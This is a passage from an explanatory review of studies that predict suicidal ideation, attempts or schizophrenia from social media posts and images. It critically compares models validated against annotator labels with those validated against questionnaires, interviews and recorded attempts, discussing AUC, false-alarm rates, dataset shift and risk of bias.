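| Model trained on | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on assessed people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy volunteers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Followers of the charity | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reported diagnoses | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
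| Self-reports checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model with the best cross-validation score did worst on the assessed people, with an AUC of 0.20. That is much stranger than a score near 0.5, which is chance level, because it means the model usually ranked healthy volunteers above patients. Reversing its output would have given an AUC of 0.80.

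Flagging all 29 people would have been correct for 20 of them. The three models trained on content labels were correct for 6, 14 and 16 people, and the patient model for 22. This comparison is easy to miss from F1 alone, because the psychiatrist-checked model's score of 0.70 looks respectable without a baseline. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.82, slightly higher than even the patient model's 0.80.

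### Why the models flagged the wrong people

Ernala and colleagues examined which words raised or lowered people's scores. In the follower model, "mental health", "illness", "help", "thanks" and "suicide" counted towards schizophrenia, while swearing and "I'm" counted against it. One would expect roughly this language from charities, clinicians and campaigners, who also follow schizophrenia charities. The model flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about being mentally ill and mentioned mental health in passing, and it missed a patient who swore a lot.

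The model trained on psychiatrist-checked self-reports gave higher scores for words closer to personal distress, such as "die", "alone", "cry" and "sorry". But it flagged a volunteer who used "creepy", "hell" and "help" in casual talk and about popular culture, and it missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies. The psychiatrists had probably removed many insincere self-reports, but they could not add patients who never mentioned their diagnosis, so the model had no examples of how those patients write.

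The researchers conclude that these models recognise people who talk openly about schizophrenia and look for support on Twitter. Their patients seldom did either, and most had private accounts. This is a case of dataset shift, in which the data a model is used on differ from its training data, so the patterns it learned may no longer hold. The same could easily happen with suicide risk models. A model trained on r/SuicideWatch learns how people write when they want strangers to answer them, and a patient in an emergency department may never have written anything like that.

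A handful of examples cannot show how many errors each cause produced. The researchers picked them after seeing the results, and some word in the text will seem to explain almost any wrong prediction.

### Small numbers and a change of platform

The test included only 29 people, which is very few. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.01 to 0.39 for the follower model's AUC, 0.15 to 0.61 for the self-report model, 0.28 to 0.74 for the psychiatrist-checked model and 0.67 to 0.97 for the patient model. The follower model's failure is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the patient model very probably beats guessing. The improvement from 0.38 to 0.51, which the paper attributes to the psychiatrists' checks, could easily be due to chance.

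The researchers could have avoided some of this uncertainty by testing the three Twitter models on all 143 participants, because those models were not trained on any of them. Only the patient model had to be tested on the 29 people left out of its training.

The change of platform is a more serious problem. The three models were trained on Twitter posts, but 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook. The split by participant was less extreme, with 105 giving Facebook archives and 38 giving Twitter archives. People write differently on the two sites, so a Twitter model might do badly on Facebook even if all its training labels were correct. The patients' archives were also far longer, with a median of 28,554 posts, compared with 1,376 for the users whose self-reports the psychiatrists had checked.

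Ernala and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the language on the two platforms, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The patients scored 0.98 and the healthy volunteers 0.84, and the researchers treated the platforms as equivalent. Later in the paper, they used a similar measure to compare each Twitter group with the patients, and took the charity followers' score of 0.907 as evidence of dataset shift. The two calculations used different text, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to see why 0.84 should count as equivalent and 0.907 as a shift.

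Patients were also more likely than volunteers to have provided Facebook archives (83% versus 58%). Classifying every Facebook user as a patient and every Twitter user as healthy would give an AUC of about 0.62 across the whole sample, so the patient model's 0.82 might partly reflect differences between the platforms. Likewise, a Twitter-trained model that gave higher scores to posts resembling its training data would have tended to rank volunteers above patients, which might help explain the 0.20. The paper does not report results for the Twitter participants alone. That would have been another small test, with 15 patients and 23 volunteers, but it would have removed the doubt about platform.

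Finally, the patient model had an advantage because it was tested on people from the same recruitment effort, with the same mix of platforms, as the people it was trained on. Its 0.82 should therefore be compared with the other models' cross-validation scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.85, and it does not stand out among them. Its performance at another hospital is unknown.

We can't tell from the study how much of the drop came from bad labels and how much from moving to Facebook, let alone how large a drop to expect for suicide. Schizophrenia is usually a lasting diagnosis, but suicidal ideation can come and go within weeks, so a suicide label can also become wrong over time.

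Whatever caused the drop, cross-validation did not predict it. The model that scored best in cross-validation did worst on people who were assessed, so a hospital choosing among the three Twitter models by their published scores would have picked the one that flagged 2 of 20 patients. The models that failed used labels based on community membership, disclosure of a history, and an expert's reading of the disclosure, which are all familiar ways of making suicide labels. It is reasonable to ask researchers who use these methods for suicide to test their models on assessed people before anyone relies on them.

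### How SAIPH predicts suicidal tweets

A model called SAIPH (Suicide Artificial Intelligence Prediction Heuristic) has had such a test on Twitter, the platform it was built for. Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation*, collected tweets between 2016 and 2019. A program searched users' timelines for word patterns that suggested suicidal ideation, and a psychiatrist then judged which matches appeared to express it. The researchers left out the phrase "I want to die" because people often use it about embarrassment. Most of the controls were users found by searching for the word "I". The control group also included users who had tweeted about suicide prevention, celebrity deaths or the film *Suicide Squad*, which makes the comparison harder and more realistic.

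SAIPH uses nine small neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples), each of which scores a tweet from 0 to 1 for one factor linked to suicide: stress, loneliness, hopelessness, anxiety, insomnia, feeling like a burden, and three versions of depression. A second program combines these scores with a measure of how positive or negative the tweet is. SAIPH then averages the results over a user's tweets to get the final risk score.

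The researchers also trained the nine networks on labels based on the content of posts. For example, they trained the hopelessness network on negative tweets that matched search terms for hopelessness and a comparison set of positive tweets. They then checked the networks on sentences from psychological questionnaires, such as a statement about not being able to cope. This tests whether a network can distinguish sentences that express stress from calm ones, but not whether it can identify people who are stressed.

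Roy and colleagues tested the finished model on 277 users who had tweeted about suicidal ideation and 2,961 who had not. They avoided the most direct form of leakage by using only tweets from at least a day before the suicidal tweet and at least a week after any earlier suicidal tweet. The AUC was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.90), compared with 0.74 for the measure of positive and negative tone alone. When they trained the model on data from before August 2018 and tested it on later data, the AUC was 0.83.

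These AUCs were calculated across events instead of people. The 277 users produced 830 suicidal tweets or similar events, most of which came from the 145 users with more than one. The AUC was 0.80 for users with a single event and 0.90 for the others. The researchers acknowledge that traces of an earlier suicidal episode might remain in the tweets after the excluded week. The AUC of 0.80 is therefore a better guide to how SAIPH would perform on someone who has never tweeted about suicide before.

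The paper concludes that SAIPH predicts ideation before people articulate it, which is true in the narrow sense that its inputs come from before the tweet. But the user may already have been having suicidal thoughts before that tweet, and the results partly support this. SAIPH's AUC was at least 0.75 wherever the researchers started the window of tweets, up to four months before the event. A score that works nearly as well four months early probably reflects lasting differences between users as well as an approaching crisis.

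To study timing, the researchers counted how often a user's tweets scored above that user's own average. When this count peaked, the odds of a suicidal tweet in the following days were about six to seven times as high. They describe such a user as seven times more likely to think about suicide within ten days, but the outcome they measured was a tweet about suicide, and sevenfold odds can still mean a low probability. The analysis was also limited to suicidal events, so it does not show how often the same peaks occur in people who never post anything suicidal.

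Roy and colleagues also compared their scores with deaths by suicide. In the timelines of nine celebrities who died by suicide, scores tended to peak about 20 days before death. This finding is interesting, but the sample is very small and celebrities are very unusual Twitter users. Average scores for 92 US counties were also weakly correlated with county suicide rates, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1) of 0.16 in August 2019 and 0.31 that autumn. Like the regional correlations in the Japanese and US studies of tweets, these county correlations do not validate the scores of individual users.

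### False alarms at an AUC of 0.88

At the cut-off that gave the best balance, SAIPH had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78.9%. The researchers found this cut-off on the test data, so both figures are probably a little flattering. If they apply to people as well as events, the model would flag about 222 of the 277 cases and 625 of the 2,961 controls, a PPV of 26%. (The paper's methods section gives 2,691 controls instead, which would make it 28%.)

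About 9% of the users in the test were cases. The table shows what the same sensitivity and specificity would mean at other base rates.

| Base rate | PPV | False alarms per correct flag |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 5.3% | 18% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 3.7% | 26 |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 52 |

The 5.3% row uses the share of US adults who reported serious suicidal thoughts in 2025. In a similar calculation, Roy and colleagues expect 2.4 false positives for every correct flag if 10% of people have suicidal ideation, and about 53 if the aim is to find people who attempt suicide. They say a health system relying on such a test alone would soon face an intolerable burden, and they suggest using it to help clinicians or to show people prevention messages that they can ignore.

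These figures all depend on the content labels being correct, and errors in the labels could raise or lower the PPV. Suppose 5% of the controls (148 people) had suicidal thoughts they never tweeted about, and SAIPH flagged 80% of them. Then 118 of its apparent false alarms would be correct, and the PPV in the test would be 40% instead of 26%. If the controls were labelled correctly but a fifth of the cases had no suicidal thoughts, and SAIPH flagged those cases as often as the rest, the PPV would be 21%. Roy and colleagues write that they cannot tell how many controls had suicidal thoughts without expressing them.

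### SAIPH scores and survey answers

In *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media*, Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues (2024) compared SAIPH scores with people's answers to a question about suicidal thoughts in the past week, scored from 0 to 3. The participants were 159 students at a university in Ottawa, with an average age of 19, and 307 people from a Canadian survey about the COVID-19 pandemic, with an average age of 49. All had agreed to let the researchers use their tweets. The outcome was therefore assessed, although only with a single question from a depression questionnaire.

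This test avoids two of the main problems with the schizophrenia study, because the model was both trained and tested on Twitter posts and the outcome was suicidal ideation. The participants were new, but the test is less independent than the paper's title suggests because Kaminsky also helped create SAIPH.

The main result is that, in both groups, SAIPH scores were more closely related to survey answers about suicidal ideation among people who tweeted more. This interaction was statistically significant in both groups when the researchers averaged the scores over the 12 days before the survey (P = 0.01 for the students and 0.03 for the others). The link was clearest for people with at least three tweets a day. That is plausible, since an average over more tweets is less noisy, but it means the evidence for people who rarely post is weak.

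The two P values should be interpreted cautiously because Kaminsky and colleagues tried many windows, from one day to several weeks, without correcting for the number of tests. In the COVID-19 group, windows of 2 to 11 days showed no comparable association. The coefficient was also about 11 times as large in the students (0.038 against 0.0035), although the two groups answered differently worded questions. Still, windows longer than 42 days gave significant results in both groups, which would be surprising if the scores contained no information about ideation.

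The AUCs are easier to compare with the original study. In the preprint by Kaminsky and colleagues, the AUC for using 14 days of tweets to identify people who gave the most severe answer was 0.71 for the students (95% CI 0.47 to 0.96) and 0.87 for the COVID-19 group (95% CI 0.74 to 0.99). The second is almost the same as the 0.88 against the content label. The students' interval is wide enough to include both guessing and near-perfect ranking. That width suggests only a handful of students chose the most severe answer. The published paper warns that the AUCs come from small samples and need cautious interpretation.

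The older group's higher AUC is also odd, because Roy and colleagues had found that SAIPH performed steadily worse as users' age increased. Chance is the most likely explanation. To estimate an AUC of 0.80 to within 0.05, researchers would need roughly 110 people with severe ideation. If 4% of Twitter users gave the most severe answer, researchers would have to survey about 2,750 users to find that many.

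### Tracking changes in suicidal ideation

Some people in the COVID-19 group answered the survey more than once, so Kaminsky and colleagues could check whether SAIPH scores rose and fell with suicidal ideation. For surveys up to two weeks apart, the correlation between changes in score and changes in ideation was 0.27 (P = 0.04). If both changes followed a bell curve, they would be both above average or both below average about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative score. That might be useful for comparing large groups, but it is only slightly better than chance for deciding whether one person has got worse since last week.

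This figure is based on limited data, since answers about suicidal thoughts changed for only 35 of the 109 people with repeated surveys. When the researchers used only tweets from the survey days, the correlation was 0.21 and not significant.

SAIPH scores were also associated with perceived stress, but not with depression or anxiety, even though the model includes three networks for depression and one for anxiety. Stress and suicidal ideation often rise together, so a model that detected stress would show some association with ideation, but it would also flag many people who were stressed and not suicidal. All the surveys took place in 2020, when many people were under stress. The researchers recognise that the pandemic could have made SAIPH look either better or worse than in an ordinary year.

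Despite these limits, the same paper uses SAIPH to measure whether people got better. After 63 suicidal tweets that received a reply within 72 hours, average scores fell over the next three weeks. After 408 tweets without a reply, the fall was smaller and not significant. Kaminsky and colleagues suggest that replying may help. They may well be right, but nobody asked these users how they were. The average scores in the final week differed little (0.72 and 0.74), and people who get replies may have more friends to begin with. SAIPH tracks ideation too loosely to replace a follow-up interview.

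The surveys give SAIPH partial support. A model trained on what people tweeted seems to provide some information about what other people say when asked about suicidal thoughts, at least if they tweet often. Roy and colleagues did not have that evidence in 2020, and it is still missing for most models trained on content labels. How much information the model provides is very uncertain, and neither group was followed to see who later attempted suicide.

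García-Martínez and colleagues, who updated their search in September 2026, include the 2020 and 2024 studies but no further validation of SAIPH. They could have missed one, because they excluded conference papers and work not published in English. They judged the original study to have a high risk of bias, partly because of how it selected its users, and the survey study to have an unclear risk. They report an AUC of 0.80 for the most severe answer when the two survey groups are combined, which is probably the best single estimate so far, although it comes from the same few people.

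## Models trained on questionnaires, interviews and recorded attempts

The SAIPH team used survey answers to test a model it had already trained. Other researchers have trained models on such answers, so their training and test labels don't depend on how someone interprets a post.

These researchers recruit social media users, get permission to read their accounts, ask them about suicidal thoughts or past attempts, and match each person's answers to their posts. They then train a model on some participants' data and test it on the rest. If Nora took part and said she no longer thinks about suicide, the researchers would label her as having no current suicidal thoughts, regardless of how an annotator labeled her post.

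### What each step costs

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, recruited 2,685 US adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants filled in eight questionnaires and let the researchers download up to a year of their Facebook posts. The researchers then removed 236 people with suspicious internet addresses, 464 who failed attention checks and 335 who had posted nothing. Of the remaining 1,650, they kept the 1,002 with at least ten posts, or 37% of those recruited.

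That last cut removed 648 people but less than 3% of the posts. It makes sense for training a language model, but the results then provide little evidence about people who rarely post, who can be a large share of those at risk. In *Social Media Content and Suicidality*, Vongtangton and Goebert (2025) studied 142 Instagram users in Hawaii, 33 of whom reported current suicidal ideation. According to the study's *Supplemental Materials*, only 67 of the 142 had any posts on their profiles, and 16 of the 33 with ideation had none. Assessing outcomes directly lets researchers count such people, but it doesn't provide any text for a model to analyze.

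The need for consent shrinks samples further. *Exploring Suicidal Ideation Using an Innovative Mobile App-Strength Within Me*, a trial with mental health service users, dropped its plan to include Facebook posts in its risk model because too few participants agreed. In *SoMe and Self Harm*, a study of depressed and suicidal young people, 15 participants let the research team view their accounts, and two of them had posted that they wanted to die.

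People who do take part differ from the general population. In the Facebook sample, 77% were women and 36% reported at least a passive wish to be dead. Ophir and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers have more depression than the public. The high base rate also makes the PPV higher than it would be in the general population.

Most of these studies used questionnaires, the cheapest way to assess people. The German-speaking Instagram study described earlier used interviews by private chat, and its main analysis had 52 people. Holding out participants for testing divides a small sample further. Ophir and colleagues trained their model on 701 users, tuned it on 150 and tested it on 151, repeating this with five random divisions.

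### Facebook posts and the C-SSRS

Ophir and colleagues measured suicide risk with a self-report version of the C-SSRS. Participants first answered questions about a wish to be dead and suicidal thoughts, and the 361 who reported either counted as "general risk". Only they saw further questions about a method, an intention or a plan, and the 132 who reported any of these counted as "high risk".

The researchers processed the posts with ELMo, a 2018 language model that converts text into lists of numbers reflecting how words are used in context, and averaged the numbers over all of a user's posts. One model predicted the C-SSRS result directly from this average. A second, multi-task model first predicted each user's personality traits, then psychosocial risks such as loneliness and worry, then depression and anxiety, and used these predictions to estimate suicide risk. It needed the other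 questionnaires only for training and made its test predictions from Facebook posts alone.

| Assessed outcome | AUC, direct model | AUC, multi-task model |
|---|---:|---:|
| General risk (361 of 1,002) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| High risk (132 of 1,002) | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The extra measures probably helped because the sample was small. The direct model learned from one yes-or-no answer per person, while the multi-task model also had 11 other scores for each person. These scores take little extra effort to collect when people are already filling in questionnaires, but annotators could not supply them by reading posts.

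The direct model's AUC of 0.62 is weak. Users at general risk were on average 3.7 years younger than the others, and if ages followed a bell curve, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.59. A model that only detected how younger people write could therefore do nearly as well. The multi-task model did clearly better, but it learned to predict depression and anxiety as steps towards predicting suicide risk, so it may mostly detect distress. C-SSRS scores had a correlation of 0.44 with depression scores in this sample. Comparing suicidal users with equally depressed users who had no suicidal thoughts would help to distinguish suicide risk from distress.

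The high-risk task is also harder because its 870 non-cases include 229 people who reported a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts but no method, intention or plan. Some of the model's false positives on this task may therefore be people a clinician would want to see.

Even the model with the best AUC here, 0.75, would produce many false positives in a less distressed population. If its scores followed bell curves, it could reach a sensitivity and specificity of about 68% each. Its PPV would then be roughly 54% in this sample and 10% in a population where 5% of people had the outcome.

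### What the correctly flagged users had written

Ophir and colleagues then looked at the test group on which the multi-task model had done best, where it had correctly flagged 33 users at general risk. They searched these users' posts for forms of "suicide", "kill" and "die" and found 72 uses. Only one was in a message directly about suicide. The rest included complaints about an aching back and jokes about a night out.

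A careful annotator looking for explicit statements would have labelled at most one of the 33 as suicidal because of these words. If the researchers had used such labels as the reference standard, they would have counted up to 32 correct flags as false alarms.

The search cannot show how often at-risk users in general wrote about suicide, because people can express suicidal thoughts without any of the three words and the researchers report the search only for users whom the model got right. Facebook posts also reach friends and relatives, who may be the people a user least wants to tell. Because the model averaged about 80 posts per user, a single explicit message would have had little influence on its output.

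The users whom the model correctly flagged were most distinguished by negative words, swearing, and words about distress, pain and hospitals. Those it correctly left unflagged were most distinguished by words about family, gratitude, celebrations and religion. These words correlate with risk, but many people who swear or have chronic pain are not suicidal. The words may also predict risk only in certain groups. In a country where few people post about church, the absence of religious words would indicate much less about a user's risk.

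An AUC of 0.95 for recognising suicidal posts is not directly comparable to an AUC of 0.70 for finding suicidal people among everyday Facebook users, because the second task is different and much harder. The model with the lower AUC could still be more useful, since a moderator can already recognise an explicit post without a model.

### Predicting the same outcome from images

*A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives* (Badian, Ophir and colleagues, 2023) used 177,220 images from 841 Facebook users, of whom 92 (11%) were at high risk on the C-SSRS. These users came from the same 2,685 recruits as the text study, so the result is not an independent replication.

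They used CLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption fits an image, with 24 simple captions, such as a photo of a sad person, a dark photo or a photo of a family. They averaged the scores for each user and fed them into a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that weights and adds its inputs. The AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.70 with CLIP's raw numbers instead of the captions and 0.62 with an older image model.

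One caption may account for most of this. High-risk users' images fitted the caption "negative feeling" better than other users' images did, and if both groups' scores followed bell curves, that difference alone would give an AUC of about 0.71. It is harder to explain why high-risk users' photos of one person looked sadder while their photos of several people looked happier. Badian and colleagues also tried captions for specific risk factors, such as drug abuse, without success. They suggest that the images did not show those risk factors.

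The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.716 to 0.724, which seems far too narrow for 92 cases. The interval describes how the average varied over 1,000 random divisions of the same 841 people, so it gives almost no information about how the model would perform on new people. A standard approximation based on the number of cases gives about 0.66 to 0.78, so the advantage of the captions over CLIP's raw numbers, which the paper reports as highly significant, could be due to chance. The intervals in the Facebook text study have the same problem. For high risk, the published interval is 0.690 to 0.707, while the approximation gives about 0.64 to 0.75 even if every user had been in a test set.

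García-Martínez and colleagues report a precision of 0.30 for the image model, so about 70% of its flags were wrong. That is better than flagging people at random, which would give a precision of 0.11.

### Two small studies and the 92% accuracy

Vongtangton and Goebert combined text, images and profile information from Instagram. Their best model had a sensitivity of 52%, a specificity of 92% and an accuracy of 82%, and the García-Martínez review gives its AUC as 0.76. Labelling every participant as not suicidal would have been 77% accurate. With only 33 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 35% to 67%. The researchers chose this model after comparing the results of six, which tends to overstate the chosen model's performance.

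The abstract lists several significant predictors, including images of art, fashion and parts of the body, but these results are fragile. The supplement compares people with and without ideation on 54 measures, among the 67 people with posts, and none of the differences is significant after correction for the number of tests. Eight of the 17 people with ideation had posted something the software classed as art, compared with 6 of the 50 others, an odds ratio of about 6.5. In a regression that also included other measures, the odds ratio was 37, with a confidence interval from 4 to 378. Two experts and the software also agreed poorly about what a sample of 25 images showed (kappa 0.22). As in the Facebook study, explicit language was of little help, since the use of words related to death did not differ reliably between the groups.

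In *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (2016), Braithwaite, Giraud-Carrier and colleagues seem to have done much better, with 92% accuracy. They began with 600 candidates on Mechanical Turk, many of them probably bots, and ended with 135 Twitter users. A four-question scale identified 17 as suicidal. The researchers excluded anyone whose last tweet was more than a month old, so the sample could not include a person who had stopped tweeting for that long during a crisis.

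A program calculated 88 measures of each person's language from their latest 200 tweets. The researchers used a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of cut-offs. The first cut-off picked out 73 people who often used words about achievement. The tree classified them as not suicidal, which was right for 72. It did the same for 40 people who used religious words, and was right for 36. Of the remaining 22 people, 12 were suicidal, and a third cut-off separated most of them from the rest. These counts come from a tree built on all 135 people. To calculate accuracy, the researchers left out one person at a time, built a tree on the other 134 and classified the person left out.

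In that test, the trees classified 124 of the 135 people correctly. Predicting "not suicidal" for everyone would have been correct for 118 (87%), only six fewer. The trees also missed 8 of the 17 suicidal people. Averaging the sensitivity (53%) and specificity (97%), as with the Weibo label, gives an AUC of 0.75, which is similar to the other studies. The study looked like an exception because it used accuracy to measure performance on a rare outcome.

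| Study | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in the study | PPV at a 5% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Badian and colleagues | 92 of 841 | 52% | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Vongtangton and Goebert | 33 of 142 | 52% | 92% | 65% | 25% |
| Braithwaite and colleagues | 17 of 135 | 53% | 97% | 75% | 52% |

All three models missed about half of the cases. The highest PPV in the table, 75%, comes from only 12 flags, 9 of them correct, and its confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The trees probably found a real signal, since 9 correct flags out of 12 is far more than chance would give, but the result may not hold in other samples. The Weibo classifier discussed earlier also counted categories of words and used a questionnaire as the outcome, and it did no better than guessing with about seven times as many people. Braithwaite and colleagues asked for replication in samples from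 outside Mechanical Turk.

### Donated tweets and dated attempts

All of these studies compared people's posts with how they were around the time they answered. The 2021 CLPsych competition (the 2019 one used Reddit posts) tested whether tweets written before a suicide attempt differ from other people's tweets. *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) describes the data, which came from people who donated their accounts to research and answered a questionnaire about past attempts. Nora would be a case here if she gave a date for her attempt, and the model would be given only the tweets she wrote before it.

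The organisers started with 3,631 donors, 1,613 of whom had attempted suicide. Only 250 of those 1,613 had the required Twitter data, date of birth, gender and attempt date, as well as some data from before the attempt. Of the 250, 68 had tweeted in the 30 days before the attempt and 97 in the six months before it. The organisers matched each of them to a donor with no reported attempt who had the same gender, a similar age and a similar number of tweets. In the six-month data, 87% of the users were women.

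To protect donors, entrants had to work inside a secure computer system with no internet access. Five of the 21 teams that signed up submitted results, each with three versions of its model for each task.

| Tweets from before the attempt | Test users | Baseline AUC | Range of the 15 entries | Entries above the baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 22 | 0.66 | 0.26–0.74 | 5 |
| Six months | 30 | 0.76 | 0.44–0.84 | 3 |

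The baseline was a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs. The 30-day results provide almost no evidence that any particular model works. If 15 independent systems had guessed at random on a test of 11 cases and 11 controls, the highest AUC among them would have been about 0.72 on average.

The best six-month result, 0.84, is harder to attribute to chance, although its confidence interval is about 0.70 to 0.99. The model started with assumptions from earlier research on language and depression, which were then adjusted to fit the tweets. Like the multi-task Facebook model, it used psychological knowledge to make up for a shortage of cases. It flagged 11 of the 15 people who went on to attempt suicide and 1 of the 15 who did not.

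With only one false alarm among 15 people, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%. If 0.9% of users attempted suicide, as in the US adult survey for 2025, the PPV would be about 9% at the observed false-positive rate, and between 2% and 36% over that range. The paper's conclusion reports high predictive power and an F1 of up to 0.823, but the results table lists that figure as an F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity. Flagging every user would have scored 0.83.

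Qntfy, the company that runs the donation platform, had earlier reported AUCs of 0.89 for 30 days of tweets and 0.93 for six months. MacAvaney and colleagues warn against comparing these with the competition results. The earlier data included 418 people who had attempted suicide, some of whom the researchers found because they had written publicly about an attempt.

The same competition series returned to Reddit posts in 2024, and Chim and colleagues asked entrants to find passages in them that supported a given risk level. Studies that use private data may also lack an assessed outcome. Qadir, Choudhury and Wisniewski studied the private Instagram conversations of people aged 13 to 21, but their aim was to detect language about self-harm or suicide.

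### Performance by outcome type in 18 studies

The review by García-Martínez and colleagues covers 18 studies whose models use some psychological information, such as emotion words or depression scores. Eight tested their models against assessed outcomes and ten against content labels. The Braithwaite study is not among the 18, and the review excluded conference papers such as the one on the 2021 competition.

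| | Assessed outcome | Content label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Studies | 8 | 10 |
| Studies with an AUC in the review | 7 | 4 |
| Main AUCs | 0.61–0.80 | 0.88–0.995 |
| Risk of bias: high / unclear / low | 4 / 4 / 0 | 9 / 1 / 0 |
| Concern about applicability: high / unclear / low | 4 / 2 / 2 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Low risk of bias in the outcome domain | 8 | 6 |

The AUCs against content labels are all higher than the main AUCs against assessed outcomes. Of the four models with an AUC against content labels, three exceed 0.90 and the fourth, SAIPH in its original test, is at 0.88. On assessed outcomes, the main AUCs range from 0.61 for the Weibo classifier to SAIPH's combined 0.80. The Weibo figure applies only to people who had told others about their suicidal thoughts.

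Models tested against content labels do not always score highly. Yeskuatov, Chua and Foo tested a model on 785 Reddit posts that psychiatrists had labelled, and its F1 was 0.71. The other content-label studies that gave no AUC reported an F1 of at least 0.85 or an accuracy of 93%, but these figures depend on how common the positive label was.

The eight studies with assessed outcomes are also not fully independent. Two analysed the same Instagram interviews, and the Facebook text and image studies recruited from the same pool of people. The 0.61 to 0.80 range therefore comes from fewer than eight separate groups of people.

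García-Martínez and colleagues used PROBAST+AI, a checklist for prediction models, to rate each study's risk of bias (whether its methods could distort its results) and applicability (whether its participants, inputs and outcome fit the review question). Overall, 13 studies had a high risk of bias, 5 had an unclear risk and none had a low risk. The most common problems were in the analysis, such as small samples and a lack of independent testing. Applicability was a high concern in 14 studies, including all ten with content labels. It was a low concern only in the SAIPH survey study and the Weibo classifier.

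The reviewers judged the outcome domain to have a low risk of bias in 14 of the 18 studies, including six that used content labels. This rating could easily mislead, because a study can get it by defining its labels clearly and applying them consistently, even if the labels describe posts instead of people. The checklist deals with that problem mainly under applicability, where the reviewers had high concern about the outcome in five of the ten content-label studies.

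Two studies that used the Maryland Reddit data received the best rating for their outcome on both bias and applicability, which seems too generous. Their labels also come from people who only read posts, so they seem to raise as much concern as the labels in the other studies.

### Why labels explain only part of the gap

Badian and colleagues argue that labels based on post content might inflate AUCs, because users get the "suicidal" label for the same language that the model then detects. This argument is convincing when the model's input includes the posts used to assign the label. It applies less to SAIPH, which reached an AUC of 0.88 without those posts.

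Differences in the samples also affect the AUCs. Gharat, Manivel and Prakash got the highest AUC in the review, 0.995, on about 57,000 texts, half of them suicidal, from Twitter and collections of suicidal writing. If the two halves came from different sources, a model could learn to recognise the source, as with r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers. Buddhitha and Inkpen reached 0.95 by separating 319 urgent cases from 319 matched non-urgent users on Reddit. Choosing clearly different groups raises an AUC, though an even split alone does not. The Facebook studies had to separate people with suicidal thoughts from everyone else who had signed up, including people who were depressed or had milder thoughts.

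The tasks also differ. Some content-label models classify a single post that an annotator has also read, whereas the Facebook models had to infer a person's answers from a year of posts about other things. Classifying single posts would probably produce higher scores even if the labels were perfect in both cases.

The researchers also tested their models in different ways. Some used cross-validation, others used a single held-out set, and the review describes only the SAIPH survey study as an external validation. In either group of studies, choosing the best of several models on the same data used to report its performance can raise the score.

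Some differences between the studies put models trained on assessed outcomes at a disadvantage. Their studies had hundreds of participants, while many content-label studies had thousands of posts for training. People can also answer a questionnaire inaccurately, and errors unrelated to their posts pull the AUC towards 0.5. Several of the models used older methods, such as ELMo and word counting, which are far worse at interpreting text than current language models, so newer models might score above 0.80.

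SAIPH comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same model scored 0.88 against content labels and 0.80 against survey answers. That gap is much smaller than the one between the best content-label models and the Facebook models. However, the two SAIPH tests also differed in the people, years and definitions of a case, and the 0.80 figure is imprecise.

A better experiment would vary only the labels. Annotators could label the posts of the 1,002 Facebook users without seeing their C-SSRS answers. Researchers could then train one model on the annotators' labels and an otherwise identical one on the C-SSRS answers, and score both models against both the labels and the answers for the same held-out users. Comparing one model's two scores would show the effect of the reference standard, and comparing how well the two models predict the C-SSRS answers would show the effect of the training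 labels.

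## What clinical measures of suicide risk leave uncertain

The proposed experiment with the Facebook users would treat their C-SSRS answers as the truth, but some of those answers are probably wrong. Some people hide suicidal thoughts from interviewers or click through online surveys without reading the questions. Hospital and death records also contain errors. Whether these measures are better than content labels depends on how large their errors are and whether a model reading posts would make the same ones.

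### The C-SSRS as an interview

In a C-SSRS interview, a trained interviewer asks whether someone has wished to be dead and whether they have thought of killing themselves. The interviewer then asks whether they have a method in mind, some intention of acting, or a plan. Severity is rated from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (intent with a plan) based on the answers. The interviewer also asks about preparations and attempts, including attempts that the person or someone else stopped.

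The result of a clinical measure depends on the period it covers. Nora's lifetime result would be positive because of her attempt, but her past-month result would be negative if she had no suicidal thoughts that month. A researcher who used the lifetime result to measure current risk would repeat the mistake in her "Attempt" label.

Youngstrom, Hameed and colleagues (2015), in *Direct Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of Multiple Interview and Patient-Rated Assessments*, gave 199 psychiatric inpatients the C-SSRS and an interview based on one of two versions of another scale. They had no perfect standard for comparison, so they used latent class analysis, which estimates each patient's true status from the pattern of results across several measures. Against that estimate, the C-SSRS had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 100% for past-month suicidal ideation, and 90% and 98%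 for past-month attempts.

The specificity of 100% is based on only about 20 people, because about 90% of the patients had recent ideation. The same interviewer also gave each patient all the assessments on the same day, so a patient who hid suicidal thoughts in one interview probably hid them in the next. The analysis would then count that patient as having none. The study is good evidence that the scales agree, but it can't show how many patients hid their thoughts on both.

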